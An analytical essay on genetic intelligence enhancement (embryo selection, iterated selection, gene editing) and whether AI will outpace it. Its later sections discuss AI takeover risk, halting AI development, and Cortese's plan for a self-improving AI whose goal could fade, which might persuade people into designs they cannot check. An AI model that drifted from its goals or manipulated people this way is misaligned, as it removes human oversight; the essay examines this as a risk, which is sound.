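In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues simulated embryos from the DNA of real couples and of strangers they paired on a computer. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports a predicted gain of about 3 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, and 2.5 for the best of five. The researchers also checked whether the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in large families with grown children. In some families that child was well below average height, according to Live Science's *Will parents soon have the power to decide how tall or intelligent*. A selected child's IQ could be nearly 20 points above or below the prediction.

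Scores have improved since then, and several companies now sell them. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from Heliospect's scores at 3 to 7 points, depending mostly on how many embryos the couple has. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, another company, Herasight, claims 6 to 9 points and accuses its competitor Nucleus of making misleading predictions. Some parents pay up to $50,000 for tests that include IQ, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited by UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine.

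Herasight's claim is arithmetically possible. The company says its score correlates at about 0.45 with general ability among siblings. Ability also depends on things other than genes, so the correlation with genetic differences alone would be higher, roughly 0.63. The formula would then give about 7 points for the best of ten. But the company keeps part of its method secret, so outsiders can't check the score.

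An independent critique, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, is much less optimistic. It uses data from siblings to argue that the best of ten embryos could gain at most about 6 points, which amounts to replacing the 7.5 in the formula with 3.9. A person's score typically changes by 8 points between one IQ test and the next, and the two sides may disagree partly because they treat that noise differently. Herasight raises its correlation by more than a quarter to allow for the test's unreliability. This is reasonable in principle, because genes affect ability and not luck on the day, but the result then depends on knowing exactly how unreliable the test was.

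Most couples also have less to choose from than the number of embryos suggests. In a New England Journal of Medicine study of scores for educational attainment, described in UCLA Anderson Review, a couple had only about a 3 per cent chance of producing two viable embryos with scores at opposite ends of the range.

A gain of a few points therefore seems plausible for a couple with plenty of embryos and a good polygenic score, though an average IVF patient should expect less. This modest step also has a safety advantage over most brain augmentation, because the couple could have had the same child without selection.

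### Ten generations in a laboratory

To get far beyond a few points, parents would have to select more than once. The usual way takes about thirty years per round, because the selected children have to grow up and have children of their own. Iterated embryo selection would do it without waiting for anyone to be born. In Shulman and Bostrom's description, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes, laboratory workers would:

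1. test a group of embryos and keep those with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within six months or less;
3. combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos;
4. repeat until the genetic changes are large.

If choosing the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points each round, ten rounds would add 115 points in five years or less. Even at an accuracy of 0.32, they would add 37. The ten rounds would need about 10,000 embryos altogether if the laboratory never crossed two related embryos. Testing 10,000 siblings once and choosing the best would gain only 29 points, even if the genetic score predicted perfectly.

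Avoiding crosses between relatives, however, means that a couple who paid for the whole process would supply only about 0.2 per cent of their child's DNA. Two donors produce each embryo in the first round, four contribute to each embryo in the second, and 1,024 contribute to the final one. With fewer donors, the child would be more closely related to the couple, but the laboratory would have to use some of its selection to remove recessive variants that cause harm when a child inherits the same one from both parents.

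Expecting ten equal gains is also too optimistic. Once every embryo has two copies of a helpful variant, there is nothing more to gain from it. The score also becomes less accurate, because many of its variants are only markers that sit near the ones that affect intelligence, and the reshuffling of DNA separates them over several generations. The laboratory couldn't easily detect this, since it would have no children to test.

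The main technical obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* points out that the whole cycle would have to work reliably, generation after generation, and that progress in the field follows no clear trend from which to predict when this will be possible. Sperm and eggs also carry chemical marks that affect which genes an embryo uses, so a cell with excellent genes but the wrong marks may not develop into a healthy child.

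If laboratories learned to make eggs but couldn't yet repeat the cycle safely, parents would still benefit because they could choose among far more embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease and Boost* reports that Herasight is interested in lab-grown eggs and sperm for this reason. The table suggests that parents might gain about 12 points with a hundred embryos and an accuracy of 0.63.

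### Editing an embryo

Selection can only choose among variants the parents or donors already have, whereas gene editing could change the DNA itself. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the possible effects of editing many places in an embryo's DNA at once. Changing ten variants would reduce the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent, and changing five would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. They think it may become possible within about thirty years to edit tens or hundreds of variants.

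Visscher and colleagues think editing could conceivably produce large changes in intelligence one day, but they didn't model it. Intelligence would be a harder target than cholesterol, which is easy to shift in theory because a few rare variants are very protective and almost nobody has them. The common variants behind most complex traits usually have effects of less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, or under 0.15 IQ points per copy. At 100 places in the genome, an embryo has 200 copies of DNA, and on average half of them might already have the better variant. Editing the other 100 would add less than 15 points. More edits would add more, but each would bring another chance of damage.

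Editing also requires more knowledge than selection does. Someone choosing among embryos can use a marker that doesn't itself affect intelligence, because siblings who inherit it usually also inherit a nearby variant that does. Editing only the marker would do nothing for intelligence and might have other effects. If a fifth of the edits were mistakes of this kind, the gain would be a fifth smaller. Visscher and colleagues say that geneticists have identified very few of the variants that cause common diseases, but they expect this to change within a generation.

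An editor can also cut DNA in the wrong place. Many variants affect several traits, so a change that reduces the risk of one disease may raise the risk of another. For these reasons, even people in the industry don't expect to use the method soon. SynBioBeta quotes Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight as saying that editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away".

### Editing an adult

Some supporters of human intelligence amplification have proposed making the same genetic changes in an adult's brain, and guess that this might at best add 30 to 45 IQ points.

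Editing an adult brain would be harder than editing an embryo, first because the editing machinery would have to reach far more cells. An embryo begins as one cell, while an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the walls of its blood vessels keep out most large molecules. Doctors would probably have to use viruses or tiny fatty particles to carry the machinery, and they would miss many cells. A clinic can also test an embryo and discard it if something has gone wrong, but doctors could not find and remove all the damaged neurons in an adult. If each edit had a one in a thousand chance of damaging a cell, 100 edits would damage nearly a tenth of the cells they reached, or about eight billion neurons if they reached them all.

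Even perfect delivery might achieve little. The studies behind polygenic scores compare people who have had different variants since conception, so they don't show what happens when someone acquires a variant at forty. If the variant affects how the brain grows before birth or how easily a child learns, it may come too late to help an adult. Some variants presumably affect how neurons work throughout life, and those could still help, but nobody knows what share of the total effect comes from them. Visscher and colleagues are also cautious about treating traits that depend on many genes in living patients, particularly when the tissue is as hard to reach as the brain.

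### Predictions beyond anyone who has lived

A polygenic score adds up small effects, which seems to be a good approximation within the normal range. Visscher and colleagues note that most of the genetic variation seen in human studies and animal breeding experiments adds up in this way. The sum is less reliable for predicting a person unlike anybody in the data, just as someone who has baked a hundred cakes for between 25 and 35 minutes may know precisely what an extra minute does and still be wrong about a cake that bakes for three hours.

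Ordinary people have a mix of helpful and unhelpful variants. Probably nobody has ever had nearly all the helpful ones, so if some of them are harmful in combination, no study could have noticed. Side effects also grow with the size of the change. Suppose every 15 points of IQ added a tenth of a standard deviation of susceptibility to an illness that affects 1 per cent of people. A gain of 3.7 points would raise the risk to about 1.1 per cent, which nobody would notice, but a gain of 115 points would raise it to about 6 per cent.

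Sources disagree about whether such side effects are likely. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says that variants linked with intelligence generally go with less disease, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that variants linked with finishing college also raise the risk of bipolar disorder. Both could be right, since education depends on more than intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary test would suggest asking why the helpful variants haven't already spread to everyone.

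Animal breeding shows that selection can take a population well beyond its original range. Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, but many have leg and heart problems. Breeders raised every generation and saw how the birds turned out, a step that iterated selection leaves out.

Visscher and colleagues mention that the danger could be limited by allowing only combinations of variants that already occur in living people. Even this rule would permit large changes, since perhaps one person in two billion has all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's disease. But it would keep edited children within the present human range, much as Agar recommends.

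### Choosing for a child

Every method except adult editing benefits the child and leaves the mother's own mind unchanged, so the mother has to understand a change that her child will undergo.

This avoids some of the earlier problems. Nobody loses touch with her old friends or wonders whether she will survive the treatment, because the child has no earlier self to betray. But it also removes the main safeguard of a gradual path, experience of the previous step. The child can't compare her life with the one she would have had. If the expected gain is 4 points and the child's IQ may be 20 points off the prediction, her mother won't be able to tell from the child's intelligence whether the selection worked. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of that size, researchers would need to wait for about 220 selected children and 220 others to grow up, and then compare them.

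The mother can learn how a polygenic score works, and she already knows people who are a few IQ points smarter than she is. It is harder for her to judge whether the change is good, because she can only use her own values, and her daughter may grow up to have different ones. Parents face this problem whenever they choose a school, but a child who hates her school can complain and perhaps move, and she can't have her genome changed back if she dislikes what they selected.

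Visscher and colleagues list the objection that altering the genes of future people violates their right to make choices about their own bodies, and the counterargument that future people have a right to health. No child has ever chosen her own genes, so selection doesn't take away a choice she would otherwise have had, but it does make somebody responsible for the result.

It is hard to say that embryo selection helped or harmed a child, because she wouldn't exist if her parents had picked another embryo. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. She could hardly object to being selected unless her life was so bad that she wished she had never been born. Editing an embryo that the parents would have implanted anyway is different, because the child could say that she would have been better off without the edit. Visscher and colleagues add that very extensive editing might also change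 who is born, and they think society should still care about the well-being of whoever is born.

Professional bodies have mostly responded by distinguishing disease from other traits. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) says that clinics should not use polygenic testing to select for nonmedical traits, and in December 2025 it concluded that the testing wasn't ready for clinical use even against disease. ESHRE, its European counterpart, considers predictions for individuals highly unreliable, so parents may not be able to give informed consent. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) describes laws in Australia, the UK, Italy, Switzerland and France that, in various forms, allow selection only to avoid disease. The distinction makes some sense as a substitute for the child's consent, because almost anyone would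 agree to a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, while people might differ greatly in how much they value a few more IQ points.

After the first generation, ordinary embryo selection could come close to Brennan's generational path, in which parents know from experience what they are passing on. A woman who was herself selected as an embryo could draw on her own life, and the lives of others like her, when deciding whether to select among her own embryos. At one round per generation, ten rounds would take about three centuries.

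Iterated selection covers the same genetic distance in a few years because the embryos of the first nine rounds never grow up. As a result, nobody can report what life is like at 20 points above the starting level, or at 60. Each round changes the genome only slightly, but the child born at the end has the changes from all ten. Her parents would have to choose a mind far beyond their own without having met anyone at the levels in between.

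Visscher and colleagues see an advantage in editing adults, because people could wait until they were able to decide for themselves. But of the genetic methods, adult editing is the one we have least reason to think would raise anyone's intelligence.

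## Whether machine intelligence would overtake human enhancement

A child whose parents chose her as an embryo in 2026 will be old enough to do research in about 2050. If machines do research far better than people by then, her few extra IQ points will make little difference outside her own life. Several writers who think people could become much more intelligent also expect machines to do so first. Some of them want to hold the machines back until people have caught up, others want people to join with the machines, and one has proposed that people and machines take turns.

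### Why Bostrom expects machines to win

According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to part of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Laboratories might do this through repeated embryo selection, or by "spell-checking" genomes to remove the mutations that everyone carries. But he expects progress to be slow, partly because each generation has to grow up, and he thinks the result would be at best a weak form of superintelligence.

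Machines have greater potential than enhanced people, because an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a living one, and engineers can copy a trained machine along with everything it knows, while every child has to start from the beginning. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom writes that no amount of enhancement would let people keep up. Machines would even overtake people sooner, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favours enhancing people first, because he would rather have more competent people overseeing the change, even if it came somewhat sooner.

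One participant in the reading group rewrote Good's argument about an intelligence explosion with people in place of machines, so an extremely intelligent person improves other people, who improve others in turn. Another replied that even someone far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann wouldn't have time to become an expert in every field. Machines can easily avoid this problem, since a thousand copies of one system can each study a different subject.

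Bostrom doesn't expect implants to close the gap either. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants had worse verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory than patients without them. Healthy people would want a large benefit before taking such a risk. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, so a faster connection would add little unless the rest of the brain could make sense of the extra information. An implant that also upgraded that processing would amount to an artificial brain, and its makers could run it on a computer without operating on anyone. This is a strong argument against implants as a way to beat AI, but a modest implant might still be useful to its owner.

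Chalmers thinks that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems would probably mean giving up the brain's biological core entirely. He sees four possible futures for people in a world with such systems: extinction, isolation from them, life as their inferiors, or integration with them as equals, which he prefers. If the woman at the clinic wants to be the machines' equal, she will have to decide whether she could survive having her whole brain replaced. If she only wants to think better than she does now, their speed matters much less, just as an amateur can enjoy getting better at chess without ever beating a computer.

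### Twenty years against four months

*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) estimates that genetic enhancement is 15 to 30 years from wide use, and that the first children would need at least another 20 years before they contributed much to science. That puts their contributions 35 to 50 years away, in roughly 2060 to 2075. Regulation accounts for some of the delay. A company can release a new AI model within days, while a new treatment usually takes years to reach patients.

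Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but an adult who suddenly became much cleverer might still need about ten years to master a new field. Implants are also slow to develop. Neuralink's first patient received his implant in January 2024, and the device was still experimental more than two years later.

AI researchers measure progress partly by the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of task the best systems complete in half of attempts had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a doubling time of about four months for tasks that systems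 complete in 80 per cent of attempts.

These rates produce very different results after three years. The table starts from a 16-hour task, about the longest that METR's tests can measure.

| If task length doubles every | Growth in three years | Length of task after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 times | 14 weeks of full-time work |
| 4 months | 512 times | 4 years of full-time work |
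| 89 days | About 5,000 times | 40 years of full-time work |

None of these is a reliable forecast. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The trend must slow at some point, because doubling every four months for 20 years would multiply the length of tasks by a billion billion, but nobody knows when. Even the slowest rate in the table is fast compared with a child growing up, so enhanced people are unlikely to arrive first unless AI progress stalls soon or somebody stops it.

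### Halting AI until enhanced people are ready

In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems, because he expects a superintelligent machine to kill everyone. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who surveyed methods of enhancement, says Yudkowsky hopes that much cleverer people would use the time a ban provided to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals compatible with human welfare. Benson-Tilsen shares this hope, and wants there to be many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

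The obvious objection is that some people with enhanced intelligence would build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen discusses this worry in his 2025 essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (the title refers to human intelligence amplification and the risk of human extinction). He gives only the reasons to think amplification would help, and leaves the opposing case for later.

Benson-Tilsen begins with Bostrom and Ord's "reversal test", in which anyone who thinks more intelligence would be dangerous should consider whether less would be safer. He thinks it wouldn't be, and that it would be a strange coincidence if people were already at the safest level, so more intelligence is probably better. The weak point is his assumption that less intelligence wouldn't be safer. If people had always been considerably less intelligent, they would probably never have built a computer, let alone a dangerous AI system.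 Someone can believe this without wanting to make anybody less intelligent.

His better argument is that good results are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes a great deal of knowledge. People who only want powerful AI can keep trying until something works, while people who want it to be safe may get one attempt, because the first failure could kill everyone. They have to understand the problem in advance, so extra brainpower should help them more.

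Even if that is true, it may not be enough. Suppose AI researchers would need 20 years to build a superintelligent system, and safety researchers would need 60 to learn how to control it. If enhancement doubled the speed of AI research and tripled the speed of safety research, the system would arrive after 10 years and the solution after 20. The gap would shrink from 40 years to 10, but the solution would still come too late. In this example, enhancement helps only if AI development is halted for the last ten years.

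Benson-Tilsen also expects cleverer AI researchers to be more frightened of what they are building. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and immediately see what is coming. He thinks such people would find it harder to fool themselves about AI. If nearly all the cleverest people said AI was lethal, the remaining researchers might also lose confidence in their work. He admits that very clever people can deceive themselves too. So far, some of the most capable researchers disagree, with some building these systems and others warning against them.

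A richer society might have less reason to take risks with AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, companies could no longer claim that they needed superintelligent machines to do it. But those companies would still have competitors, and they could hire some of the geniuses. Even small gains in intelligence would give them more people to hire. If everyone gained 4 IQ points, the share of people above 145 on today's scale would rise from about 0.13 per cent to 0.31 per cent.

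Benson-Tilsen answers that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, that is another hard problem, and solving it may take more brainpower. He doubts the sincerity of critics who raise the objection but don't spend their time trying to fix society. This is unfair, because someone can notice a flaw in a plan without devoting her life to correcting it. His answer could also excuse almost any harm that enhanced people did, by treating it as a reason to enhance more of them.

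### Whether their values would stay human, and whether a halt would hold

Even people who began with good intentions might change as they became much more intelligent. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* goes further, claiming in its title that this problem seems harder to solve than the equivalent one in machines. People have tribal loyalties and strong emotions, and a much cleverer person could act on them more effectively.

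One good reply is that an enhanced child, unlike a machine, would still have a human brain and grow up among other people. Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger is much greater for brain emulations than for methods that start with a normal brain. Another good reply is that an enhanced person with terrible values couldn't quickly make many copies of herself. Benson-Tilsen adds that if enhancement were widely available, the majority who behave morally would become better at restraining the few who don't. Wide availability depends on the price, and embryo tests that include IQ are already expensive.

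The halt itself may be harder to defend. It would have to last 35 to 50 years on the estimate above, and faster and cheaper computers would make it easier to break over that time. In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) considers treating self-improving AI like nuclear weapons under international law. He thinks this would work less well than it does for weapons, because a group that broke the law successfully might become too powerful to punish. Governments would have to catch the group before it finished, and he suggests a global surveillance system might help.

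Benson-Tilsen lists stopping AI progress, and persuading almost everyone to leave it alone for a century, among the things nobody knows how to do. He thinks these too might need more brainpower. This makes the plan partly circular, because people need a halt to have time to raise enhanced children, and may need those children to maintain the halt. An imperfect halt would still be useful. If it delayed dangerous AI by 20 years, a few enhanced researchers might have time to help, and everyone else would have 20 more years to work on the problem.

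### Merging with the machines

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both proposed that people merge with AI. When Musk presented Neuralink's work in 2019, he said that even benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough connection to the brain would give them the option to merge with AI. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that, for a machine, communicating with a person at present speeds would be like talking to a tree.

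In a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*, Altman wrote that merging with machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He expected two species that both wanted to be dominant to come into conflict, and he thought humans might otherwise just start up digital intelligence and then fade away. His idea of merging is much broader than Musk's. It could involve electrodes in the brain or a very close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones.

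Altman's version is easy to achieve but wouldn't let people keep up with the machines, since having a brilliant friend doesn't make a person brilliant. Musk's version relies on a faster connection, which would help only if slow communication were the main limit. It probably isn't, because people seem to make deliberate choices at about 10 bits per second.

Such a partnership might develop as it did in chess. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a good player working with a computer could beat the best programs playing alone, but the programs kept improving until a human partner had little to add. In the reading group on *Superintelligence*, one participant thought that a team of people with better and better AI would have no upper limit to its intelligence, and another replied that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. Both could be right, because the woman's partnership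 might become steadily more capable while her own share of the thinking shrank almost to nothing.

### Cortese's plan for taking turns

Cortese wants people and machines to improve at the same rate so that no mind ever becomes far more intelligent than those around it, which he thinks is the source of the danger. In his proposal, an AI system able to improve itself would do so in small increments. Before each one, it would devise a test, somewhat like the Turing test, to compare its intelligence with that of humans, and work out how to raise human brains to its next level. It would treat this as a necessary part of its own upgrade.

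He is responding to the idea of building a machine whose original goals survive every change it makes to itself. He doubts this is possible, and thinks it would be wrong to let a machine decide humanity's future or to impose permanent values on a mind that can change itself. If everyone became more intelligent together, people could keep making their own decisions and check one another's answers, whereas a single superintelligence would have nobody to correct its biases.

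Cortese's plan seems to need a goal that survives repeated self-improvement, though he claims it avoids that need. The machine has to keep the goal of raising people's intelligence before its own, however many times it rewrites itself. If that goal faded after the fifth increment, the machine would raise its own intelligence without raising people's first. The machine would also design both the treatment and the test of whether it had worked, so people would have to trust the machine at the stage when they were supposed to be its equals.

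Machines could also change themselves faster than people can, as Cortese recognises. A machine only has to rewrite a file, while a person needs a physical way to alter her neurons. He worries that altering too many at once would break the continuity of her experience, as if surgeons had replaced a large part of her cortex with someone else's. If people need five years for each increment and a machine needs a month, a machine that waits for people would take one increment in the time a rival that didn't wait could take 60. Cortese proposes that people gradually replace their brains with software, so that they could change themselves as easily as machines do. This brings him close to Chalmers's position, because only people who gave up their biological brains would be equal to machines.

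### What the order means for someone choosing each step

A successful halt would seem to suit the woman at the clinic, because nobody would need to hurry. But Brennan's path takes centuries, and Benson-Tilsen wants extraordinary people within decades. Going from an average mind to a one-in-a-trillion mind in a single generation would skip the levels in between, so nobody could live at each one for a while and report what it was like. The change would also happen to children whom adults had created partly to do a particular job.

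If superintelligent machines came before human enhancement and were safe, a person who wanted to improve her mind in small steps might have plenty of time. A machine might be able to make the many coordinated changes that Yudkowsky thinks a brain upgrade would require, and explain as much of them as she could follow. She could stop after one step, or wait 20 years before the next, without putting anyone in danger. But she couldn't check a design she didn't understand, and the machine could probably persuade her to accept it. If the machines weren't safe, she might die before taking any steps.

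Merging or taking turns would let her start sooner, but the pace of AI progress would determine her timetable. Under Cortese's plan, her refusal would either delay the next increment for everyone or leave her behind. Merging would put less formal pressure on her. But if the length of the tasks AI systems could take on doubled every four months, and she wanted five years to get used to each change, it would double 15 times before her next decision.
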